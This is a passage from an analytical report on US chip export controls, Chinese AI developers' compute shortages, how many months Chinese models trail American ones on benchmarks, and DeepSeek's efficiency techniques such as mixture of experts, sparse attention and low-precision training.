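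However, Chinese chipmakers already have more customers than they can supply. An analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues says that SMIC is running at 98 percent of capacity and that DeepSeek faces a wait of more than a year for the latest chips. Keeping out H200s would therefore help Chinese chipmakers mainly in later years, when they will need buyers for the chips from their new factories.

Security fears could mean two things. Officials may worry that American chips contain hidden functions, but then it would be odd to let the country's largest internet companies train models on them. They may also worry that Washington will cut off the supply once companies depend on it, and they have good reason to. Within a few days in November, Nvidia confirmed that it had stopped shipping H200s and the United States restricted rentals, so both legal sources of good foreign chips shrank at once. The pattern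 of approvals and refusals best fits a mixture of protection and fear of dependence.

The companies and the government therefore want different things. A developer that lacks chips loses customers and research time now, while officials can accept a few bad years in exchange for a chip industry that Washington can't cut off. Beijing's refusal reflects how officials weigh that choice, so it isn't evidence that developers have enough chips.

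Beijing chose to forgo the 600,000 chips, which weakens the claim that American policy causes the shortage. By the delay formula used earlier, those chips were worth about three months to an average developer. But Beijing would probably worry less about dependence if Washington had not spent four years cutting off chips.

### The rental rule: company forecasts

Chinese companies get something like 30 percent of their AI compute from data centres abroad. By the same formula, losing all of it would set an average developer back about four months, and one that rented 80 percent of its compute abroad about a year and a half. Companies can keep their existing rentals until February 2027, and the Bureau may license some of them after that.

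Tencent was one of the first companies to respond, on an earnings call on 18 November. Its president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and that the next version of the company's Hunyuan model would take longer to train. Ganglani reports that the chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, saw no effect on the cloud business, which mostly runs finished models and needs only a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Lau had sounded much more relaxed in May 2025. Executives normally try to reassure shareholders, so his change of tone is fairly good evidence that Tencent expects a real delay.

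东方财富网's *腾讯高管谈最新收紧限制对AI影响* (2026) reports Tencent's executives as saying that the compute they could use, both rented and their own, had already shrunk. They said this a day before the rule took effect and three months before existing rentals needed a licence. If this account is accurate, something other than the legal deadline must have reduced the supply. The most likely cause is Nvidia, which, according to Downing, had already imposed a 51 percent non-Chinese quota on its cloud partners by 9 November.

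Lau's forecast can be tested. Tencent released a major version of Hunyuan about every two months in 2026, according to ifeng's *腾讯：受芯片限制，下一代模型训练需更长时间* (2026), so a gap of five or six months before the next one would fit his warning. But a single late model would be weak evidence, since developers also delay models for other reasons, and Tencent could now blame a chip shortage for such a delay.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said on 19 November that the rule would affect the next year's products and services, and that cloud revenue growth could slow to between 30 and 45 percent before recovering to 50 percent or more by 2028. Alibaba's AI and cloud revenue had grown by 53 percent in the latest quarter. Wu also said the company might scale back its long-term target for building data centres, according to Kok and colleagues, but he kept its revenue and profit targets for 2030.

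Wu thought it was too early to say how the rule would affect Alibaba's Qwen models. He claimed that chips from T-Head, Alibaba's own chip division, could already train very large models, but he did not expect T-Head to increase production until 2027 or 2028. He said Alibaba would then be better able to control how fast it improved its models, which sounds like an admission that a lack of chips limits the pace now.

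Outside analysts mostly expect a slowdown as well. Benjamin Ho of the bank Maybank told Kok and colleagues that new models would come out significantly more slowly, and that the slowdown would worsen over the following months. AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) quotes experts who expect a short-term setback and a stronger push for Chinese chips. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* is gloomier, partly because American developers were also restricting the use of their models' outputs. These are all predictions, and nobody has yet measured a delay. Alibaba released its flagship Qwen4-Max in the week the rule came out, but it must have trained the model before then.

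### What lenders and suppliers have done

The measurable effects so far are on the financing and sale of data centre capacity. Banks and funds are reviewing loans to Asian operators because a data centre that can't get chips may not be able to repay its debts. The table combines deals from 中财网's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026) and 商傳媒's *美晶片禁令衝擊亞洲數據中心* (2026), two Chinese-language summaries of foreign reporting.

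| Borrower | Loan | Reported reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres, owned by Bain Capital | $6.6 billion | Lenders' checks delayed |
| Zankore, a cloud company in Indonesia | $3.1 billion | Banks asked whether its chip purchases would be legal |
| Aolani, a cloud company in Singapore | $480 million | Banks asked further questions |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | One bank withdrew |
| A data centre in Thailand | $300 million | A fund withdrew |

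Kok and colleagues report that bankers have paused work on a loan, apparently Aolani's, that would pay for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site serving ByteDance. DayOne, ByteDance's largest data centre supplier, has also suspended its plan to list in the United States. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) reports that Citi and JPMorgan added terms on chip exports to the Bridge loan before the rule took effect.

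The loans in the table, excluding Zankore's, come to about $7.8 billion, the total Bloomberg gave on 25 November for four delayed deals. None had been cancelled, according to Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (2026). The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) reports that by early December lenders were increasingly asking borrowers to prove they had American licences before drawing money for chips. The latest account, AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), from 7 December, still describes delays and closer checks.

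These loans are a poor measure of how much compute Chinese companies will lose. They mostly pay for capacity that would open later, and banks may release the money once licences arrive. Many of the projects may also have no Chinese customers. According to 商傳媒, banks have lent $48 billion to South-East Asian data centres since 2023, but only about $3.6 billion of that went to projects with known Chinese operators or tenants. The other projects may also need licences for their chips, so lenders have reason to worry about all of them.

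SemiAnalysis has a more direct figure of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of its analysis. Tencent's contract in Japan cost $1.2 billion for about 37,500 H100e. At that price, $12.58 billion would pay for around 390,000 H100e, more than a third of ChinaTalk's estimate of what Chinese companies rent. This comparison is rough because contracts differ in length and the total combines delays with cancellations.

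Some suppliers have gone further than the law requires. Small rentals still need no licence, but some sellers of Nvidia chips now refuse to supply specialised cloud companies that rent any capacity to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report cited in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). At least two of Nvidia's server partners have suspended deliveries to South-East Asia.

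Part of this caution comes from Nvidia, whose board has set up a committee to oversee national security risks and compliance with export controls. Even if Chinese models do slow down in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the slowdown came from the rental rule and how much from Nvidia's own restrictions.

### Which developers are most exposed

Ho expects Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most, because they own few chips and would have to rent from their Chinese rivals. Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba invested early in data centres and hardware at home. ByteDance's exposure is harder to judge, because it has far more money than the start-ups but relies heavily on sites in Malaysia.

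SemiAnalysis thinks developers that train abroad and serve users at home may move training to China and run more of their finished models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Running a model (inference) requires fewer linked chips than training one, so it may be easier to do in rentals small enough to need no licence. But Tencent expects Chinese chips to cover inference at home, which would leave training as the main problem.

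Liang told investors that DeepSeek had built all its own clusters, which should make it less exposed, but it still ran short of computing power in November. On 16 November users of its free app and website reported new daily limits, shorter maximum inputs and notices giving "insufficient computing power" as the reason, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026). Some users reached the daily limit in less than two hours.

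The rental rule can't have caused this, since it took effect three days later. Rising demand is a better explanation. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, weekly use of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash rose from 15.8 trillion tokens in mid-September to 59.2 trillion in mid-November, according to Yicai's *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了* (2026). DeepSeek's services had also been disrupted at least five times since the start of October, including a five-hour failure. DeepSeek probably wasn't short of money, since it had reportedly just raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $16 billion).

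## How far Chinese models trail, and whether compute explains it

In 2026 the best Chinese models have trailed the best public American ones by roughly three to eight months. The shorter estimates mostly come from well-known public tests, and the longer ones from tests that developers could not see in advance. By a simple calculation, a tenfold shortage of compute should produce a lag of about eleven months. The observed lag is shorter than that, so the shortage could explain all of it, and Chinese developers have probably found ways to make up for part of the shortage.

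### How evaluators measure the lag

Evaluators measure a Chinese model's capability lag by finding the first American model that scored as well on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Estimates of the lag differ mostly because evaluators choose different benchmarks and models.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare models released years apart. American developers have made every leading model on this index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The scores are uncertain. DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6, with a confidence interval from 141.0 to 147.2. American models had reached the low end of that interval by January 2025 and the high end by about July, so V3.2 was five to ten months behind.

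*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest recent estimate of the lag. It uses a progress index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and compares open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, only with closed models that the public could use. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and its score of 337 matched a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had come out, so the lag had grown to 93 days, while Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 368.

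A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the next strong Chinese release, so it depends on the date of measurement. It also depends on what counts as a release. Customers could already use K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Counting from that day, the model was only 52 days behind.

The American government estimates a longer lag. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, including software engineering and mathematics. CAISI (2026) found that V4-Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier.

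CAISI combines results with a method from educational testing called item response theory, treating models as students and problems as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each problem a difficulty δ, and the model solves the problem with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. Because the fit also estimates how hard each problem is, CAISI can compare models tested on partly different sets of problems. On CAISI's published scale, V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. If V4-Pro has an even chance of solving a problem, GPT-5.5 has about a 93 percent chance.

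CAISI's next overall evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found a smaller lag. It rated GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from Zhipu (now Z.ai), as similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result in cybersecurity. On 70 short tests of particular skills, GLM-5.2 came closest to Opus 4.6, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). On simulated networks, which require a long series of steps, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* therefore puts the lag at four to seven months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

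| Evaluator | Chinese model | Field | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best at each time since 2023 | General | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General | 3 months |

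### What shifts the number

Developers can make their models look better on public benchmarks by training on similar problems or by choosing which results to publish. DeepSeek's own results for V4-Pro put it level with American models that were about two months old, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on one public benchmark, so a mistake in running the model is unlikely to explain the difference.

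The difference comes from some tests more than others. V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on a public set of competition mathematics problems. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4-Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. V4-Pro may have been tuned to do well on public tests, but PortBench was also harder, which left more room for the scores to differ.

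*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern, with open-weight models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

Some news reports give the gap as a percentage instead. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 percent. Converting these figures into months requires knowing how fast scores were rising. The percentage gap also necessarily shrinks as both countries' scores approach 100 percent on a benchmark.

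The same Chinese model can also match American models in one skill and trail far behind in another. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models in tests of building web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). By scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. But in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models got past step 28, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

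Cybersecurity tests may become a worse measure of general ability. Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing its weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). A poor score on such a test would partly reflect Moonshot's caution.

The true lag is uncertain because, as Raschka points out, developers may have reached his scores earlier with unreleased models. If an American company holds back a finished model for three months and a Chinese company holds its own back for one, the public figures understate the lag by two months. American companies have more reason to wait, since they can use a strong model in their own research and don't have to catch up with anyone.

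Comparisons based on open-weight models could instead overstate how far China trails, because some Chinese developers keep their best models closed. This made little difference in late 2025, at least, when Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 on Epoch AI's index and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1.

The best single estimate of the lag in general ability in 2026 is probably about six months. The private tests deserve more weight because they are harder to prepare for. But the newest Chinese models have done better than V4-Pro, and CAISI has not published an overall lag for the Kimi models.

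### How much compute the models used

Comparisons of training compute show a larger gap, but they depend on rough estimates for American models. The best-known example is R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train it, and gives a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI built the model on its earlier GPT-4o and needed little extra compute to teach it to reason. By Raschka's measure, R1 came out 130 days after the first American model of similar ability, despite the estimated tenfold gap in compute.

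The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for R1 and some later models, with GPT-4 for comparison.

| Model | Released | Training operations | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 145 |
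| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

Epoch AI calls its compute figures for GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative. If they are roughly right, GPT-5 took about 16 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking and over four times as much as Qwen3-Max.

Training compute alone predicts the scores poorly. Grok 4 took over seven times as much compute as GPT-5 but scored lower. Kimi K2 Thinking took about as much as R1 had ten months earlier but scored six points higher, presumably because Moonshot used better methods and data.

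DeepSeek's published details about V4-Pro extend the comparison into 2026. The model's main training run took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, a seventh of the estimate for GPT-5, which CAISI found V4-Pro matched. Newer American models may have taken far more. Liang believes the largest use 800 billion parameters for each token. If so, one trained on as much text as V4-Pro would have needed about 16 times as much compute as V4-Pro.

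### From a compute gap to a lag in months

The earlier delay formula counts only better algorithms, so it gives the time a developer with a fixed set of chips would need to reach its rival's present level. Chinese developers also keep adding chips, which shortens the delay. The calculation should therefore use the growth of effective compute, which combines growth in hardware with growth in how efficiently developers use it.

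Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of G each year and the follower always has 1/k as much. The follower reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown k-fold. The lag in years is therefore

lag = ln k ÷ ln G.

If hardware grows fourfold a year and better algorithms add a factor of three, G is 12. A tenfold gap then corresponds to a lag of ln 10 ÷ ln 12 = 0.93 years, or about 11 months. Conversely, a three-month lag corresponds to a gap of 12^(3/12), or 1.9 times, and a seven-month lag to a gap of 12^(7/12), or 4.3 times.

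Like the earlier formula, this one assumes that both sides learn of new methods at the same time. It also assumes that the ratio between them stays the same and that models with equal effective compute perform equally well. The growth rates are assumptions too. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, training compute grew 3.9-fold a year, close to the assumed fourfold. From GPT-4 to GPT-5 it grew only 1.6-fold a year, although OpenAI may have spent more of its compute on other things. The total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide grows about 2.5-fold a year.

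Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index has risen 90 percent faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, and effective compute grew 12-fold a year in the earlier period, it would have grown about 112-fold (12^1.9) a year since then.

| Yearly growth of effective compute | Lag from a tenfold gap | Gap implied by a 3-month lag | Gap implied by a 7-month lag |
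|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8-fold (GPT-4 to GPT-5, times three) | 18 months | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 7.5-fold (chip sales, times three) | 14 months | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 12-fold | 11 months | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| 112-fold (after the acceleration) | 6 months | 3.3 | 16 |

The last row is extreme, but it can't be ruled out. V4-Pro matched GPT-5 after eight months with a seventh of the compute, whereas algorithms improving threefold a year would only have halved the compute needed in that time. But some of the difference may come from copying American models, which helps a follower without speeding up the leader.

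Zhipu and DeepSeek, the two Chinese developers whose compute is best known, trail by less than the formula predicts with 12-fold growth. Zhipu and MiniMax together had less than a tenth of Anthropic's compute budget in 2025, so Zhipu alone should have been more than 11 months behind, but CAISI found a lag of six months. DeepSeek had a twentieth of the Americans' compute, according to Liang, which gives a predicted lag of 14 or 15 months, but CAISI found eight. The 14 or 15 months agrees better with Liang's own guess of 12 to 18 months than the 33 months calculated earlier for fixed hardware.

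Both did about as well as one would expect from companies with a fourth or a fifth of their rivals' compute, or slightly more. If the assumed growth rate is right, they performed as if they had three or four times the compute they are estimated to have had. They may have used their chips more cleverly, learned from American research, trained on American models' outputs, or had more chips than outsiders know about. If effective compute is growing much faster than 12-fold, little of this difference is left to explain.

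### Why the lag has stayed steady

In an analysis for Epoch AI, Anson Ho offers a weak guess to explain a steady lag: Chinese developers have had a roughly constant fraction of American compute. In the formula, if that fraction and the growth rate of compute are constant, the lag is constant too, however much compute both sides have. However, the gap in training compute has grown somewhat.

DeepSeek's own training runs cast some doubt on the compute explanation. They grew roughly threefold in the 16 months from V3 to V4-Pro, or about 2.2-fold a year. If American runs were growing fourfold a year, the gap in compute was widening by a factor of 1.8 each year, and by the formula DeepSeek's lag should have grown by almost three months a year. Neither Epoch AI's index nor the cybersecurity tests shows such a trend for the best Chinese models.

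A steady lag would also appear if Chinese developers were mainly imitating American ones. When a new kind of model comes out, a follower learns that the idea works, spends weeks or months finding out how, and then trains its own. Ho gives three months as an example of how long the training might take. The lag depends more on how quickly a company can learn and train than on its total stock of chips. A follower still needs enough compute for the final run, but it can skip many of the leader's failed experiments.

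Both explanations can be true. A developer six months behind its rivals might still be three months behind if it had as many chips as they do but always waited for them to go first. Compute would then explain only the other three months of the lag.

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into the part that comes from domestic compute, talent and data, and the part that comes from the United States, including smuggled chips and the outputs of American models. The measured lag reflects both, so it could stay the same while the domestic part fell further behind, if the American part grew.

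### Do good models show that the controls have failed?

Sceptics argue that Chinese models are still only months behind after four years of controls, so the controls can't have slowed their improvement much. Miller reached that conclusion in AI Frontiers in July 2025. A year later the machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, found it "surprising" that closed models, with their advantage in compute, had not pulled further ahead of open ones, according to 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models mid 2026*. He expected open-weight developers to keep pace on established benchmarks. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, he says their long-term future depends more on economics than on ability.

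The data since July 2025 mostly support Miller's description, and overall they show no clear sign that Chinese developers were falling further behind. AISI estimated the lag in cybersecurity at six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months in 2026. On Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind at release, Kimi K3 was 95 and K3.1 Pro was 64. Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in early 2026. The main exception is *How far behind are open models?*, which found that the gap grew after R1.

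It is hard to tell from Epoch AI's comparison whether the controls made a difference, because it starts in 2023, after the first chip ban. If Chinese developers had been able to buy as many Nvidia chips as they wanted, they might have caught up completely, or they might still have stayed about six months behind for lack of money or experience.

When progress speeds up, a steady lag in months means a growing gap in ability. If American scores have risen almost twice as fast since 2024, being six months behind now means trailing by almost twice as many points as before. Lambert adds that closed models tend to be more reliable and more useful than open models with similar scores, so equal scores may overstate how close the Chinese models are.

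K3.1 Pro is about as good as the best public American model of early September 2026, so the sceptics are right that export controls failed if the aim was to stop China from building models this good. Their argument is much weaker if the aim was only to slow China down, because a partly successful policy might produce a six-month lag. Smuggling weakens it further, since some of the good Chinese models may be good because the controls were poorly enforced.

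The rental rule of November 2026 could provide a better test. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Even if each new model trailed American models by no more than before at release, doubling the interval would raise Moonshot's average lag by three months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models generally could lag by up to nine months.

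If the lag is still about six months at the end of 2027, and Chinese developers really have lost much of their rented compute, it will be hard to argue that compute determines the lag. A longer lag would be more ambiguous, because American developers began restricting the use of their models' outputs at about the same time.

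## Whether talent and better algorithms can replace chips

Better algorithms have saved DeepSeek a great deal of computing power, but they can only partly make up for a shortage of chips, because its American rivals can use the same algorithms on far more hardware. To catch up through efficiency, a Chinese developer needs methods that its rivals don't have, but DeepSeek publishes most of its own. Good researchers help, but they need chips to test their ideas. AI systems, which also need chips, are starting to do part of the research.

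### Using a small part of a large model

An ordinary, or dense, language model uses all its parameters to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Each layer of DeepSeek's V4-Pro has one expert that always runs and 384 others. For each token, a component called a router scores the 384 and activates the six with the highest scores. V4-Pro therefore uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, about 3 percent, per token.

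This saves compute in training and inference. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers and its founder Liang Wenfeng, compares the company's V3 with dense models from Alibaba and Meta.

| Model | Parameters | Used per token | Operations per training token | Attention memory per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 250 billion | 70 KB |
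| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 72 billion | 72 billion | 394 billion | 328 KB |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 2,448 billion | 516 KB |

V3 needed about a tenth as many operations per token as Llama, and DeepSeek considers it at least as good. The mixture of experts doesn't account for all of that gain in efficiency, since the two models also differ in their data and training methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT, uses an estimate from earlier research that a mixture of experts halves the compute needed for a given performance.

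The method also doesn't reduce the memory the parameters take up. Even at 4 bits each, 1.6 trillion parameters fill 800 gigabytes, so developers have to spread the experts over many chips and send each token to the right ones. Zhao and colleagues calculated that with ordinary network links V3 could generate at most 67 tokens a second for a user. With the much faster links inside Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks, the theoretical limit is about 1,200. American companies are not allowed to sell those racks to Chinese companies. A mixture of experts therefore reduces the arithmetic Chinese developers need but makes them more dependent on fast links, which they also lack.

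### Storing and reading less of the text

Attention is the part of a model that determines which earlier tokens matter for the current one. As the model writes, it stores some numbers about every earlier token so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. This cache takes up fast memory, and the model reads it for each new token. DeepSeek's models learn during training to compress these numbers into a shorter list. The cache for a text of 100,000 tokens takes up 7 gigabytes in V3 and 52 in Llama, so a chip running V3 has room for more users at once.

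Nearly all of this saving is in inference. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says the model uses compressed attention to run efficiently and a mixture of experts to train cheaply. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a cache of 890 bytes per token, about an eightieth of V3's, not counting a small fixed-size store for the most recent tokens. Huawei's worst shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, so the smaller cache may be DeepSeek's most useful saving for companies that rely on Ascend chips.

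Sparse attention saves arithmetic as well. Normally a model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the work for a whole text grows with the square of its length. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small component that first gives every earlier token a rough score, using 8-bit arithmetic to save computing power. The main attention step then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, which is roughly one in sixty at the end of a 128,000-token text.

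DeepSeek added sparse attention to an existing model by training it further on about 944 billion tokens, 6 percent of the number it had originally used to train V3. The company found no substantial loss of quality. In an independent test on long texts, the new version scored four points higher than the old one.

V4 also merges the stored numbers for every four tokens into one entry, or for every 128 tokens in some layers. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that with a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as many operations per token as V3.2 and 10 percent as much cache. On short texts, where attention takes little computation, V4-Pro probably needs about a third more operations than V3.2, because it uses 49 billion parameters per token instead of 37 billion. But DeepSeek's customers send long texts, which averaged 98,000 tokens in the traffic data it published.

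The 27 percent is a saving in inference, but sparse attention also reduces the compute needed to train on long texts, and DeepSeek used it for most of V4's training. More efficient inference also helps with post-training, much of which consists of generating answers. DeepSeek used more than 10 percent as much compute for V3.2's post-training as for its pre-training.

### Calculating with shorter numbers

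An H100 can do arithmetic on 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as on 16-bit numbers, and 8-bit parameters need half the memory. But small rounding errors can build up over a long training run. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of the matrix multiplications in V3's training, but kept more precise ones for sensitive parts such as attention and the router, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains. DeepSeek also gave each small block of numbers its own scale, so that one extreme value would not make the rest less precise. To check the method, it trained two smaller models with both kinds of numbers. The relative error stayed below 0.25 percent, according to *DeepSeek: Paradigm Shifts and Technical Evolution in Large AI Models* (2025).

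Low precision saves compute in both training and inference, but it probably made DeepSeek's training much less than twice as fast. DeepSeek used 180,000 H800 hours to train on each trillion tokens. At 250 billion operations per token, each chip delivered about 3.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, almost exactly the rate assumed for an H100 using 16-bit numbers in the earlier worked example. Low precision may mostly have made up for the time lost moving data between experts over the H800's slow links.

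V4 stores most of its experts' parameters as 4-bit numbers, which again halves the memory they need. This doesn't speed up V4's calculations on existing chips, though DeepSeek thinks future chips could do them a third more efficiently.

### A small model that matches a larger one

V4.1-Flash gives an idea of the combined savings. DeepSeek released it in September 2026, five months after V4-Pro, and reports that before post-training it roughly matched V4-Pro in reasoning, coding and world knowledge. It uses at most 16 billion parameters per token and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, so its main training run took about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half of V4-Pro's 9.7 × 10²⁴. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, it would fall by only 37 percent in five months. This compares only one pair of models, tested by their own developer, but it suggests that DeepSeek's methods are improving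 quickly.

DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash does much worse against its American rivals on the hardest problems than on easier ones. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, it scored 90.6 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 89.1. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scored 31 percent and Opus 5 scored 52. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek acknowledges a remaining gap on the most challenging tasks. It says further progress will depend on scaling up data, model size and reinforcement learning together, which suggests that it still expects to need more compute despite its efficiency.

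DeepSeek also says it used no new algorithm in the model's post-training. The improvement came from data, including many practice tasks that its systems generated automatically. Generating such tasks and having a model attempt them takes chips, so some of the gains that seem to come from better methods actually come from more computation.

### The case for ingenuity

Many people who doubt that China needs more chips argue that scarcity forces its developers to invent. Their standard example is V3, which DeepSeek trained on only 2,048 H800s, chips whose connections to other chips Nvidia had slowed to comply with the export rules. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that kept the chips calculating while data moved between them, which hid nearly all of the delay. A company with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to write such software.

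Anson Ho, in an April 2026 essay for Epoch AI, adds that companies with little compute may take more risks. A failed experiment with a new design wastes less computing power when the training run is small, so a company planning a run ten times as large may prefer a proven design. DeepSeek faced such risks with V4, whose training repeatedly became unstable. The company stabilised it with two techniques that it admits it doesn't fully understand.

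However, rich companies also have strong reasons to save compute. Halving the cost of computation saves $5 billion for a company that spends $10 billion on it, but only $500 million for one that spends $1 billion. The poorer company has the stronger incentive mainly when it can't buy more chips at any price, which is close to how Liang described DeepSeek's position. Some of DeepSeek's best-known methods also build on foreign work. Its mixture of experts refines a type of design that Google used in GShard, published in 2021, before the export controls. Scarcity explains DeepSeek's work on the H800's links well, but it explains the company's other methods less well.

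Another argument is that China trains and keeps enough strong researchers to make up for its lack of chips. DeepSeek's papers describe methods worth copying, which is good evidence that it has such researchers. The papers can't show that they are better than their American counterparts, and Ho thinks the leading American companies probably have the best talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, the American salaries are still about twice as high. Ho suspects this is partly why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

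Lower pay also lets DeepSeek hire about two researchers for the price of one in San Francisco. But it makes the best ones harder to keep, and Liang told investors that losing staff was the only serious risk to the company.

The third argument is that methods spread, so a follower can skip many of the leader's failed experiments. Ho gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it in seven months with only a rough public description. Their system scored 80 percent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2, and the team may have used about half as much compute. Several developers also released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

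Chinese companies also learn from each other, because many publish their models and methods. One company's experiments can save another from repeating them, which partly makes up for China's chips being spread across many developers.

### Who gains from a saving

Ho proposes a test for all these arguments: a saving in compute narrows the gap only if it helps the developer with less compute more than it helps its rival. Suppose an American company has ten times as much compute as a Chinese one. If both adopt a method that halves the compute they need, the American company is still ahead by a factor of ten. If only the Chinese company has the method, its disadvantage falls to a factor of five, but returns to ten once the American company adopts the method too.

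DeepSeek releases its models' parameters and much of its software, which makes its work easy to copy. The leading American developers publish far less about how they train their best models, so the exchange of ideas may favour the Americans. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that models trained on small budgets catch up in the long run as better methods spread through the field, but accepts that secret methods could slow this substantially.

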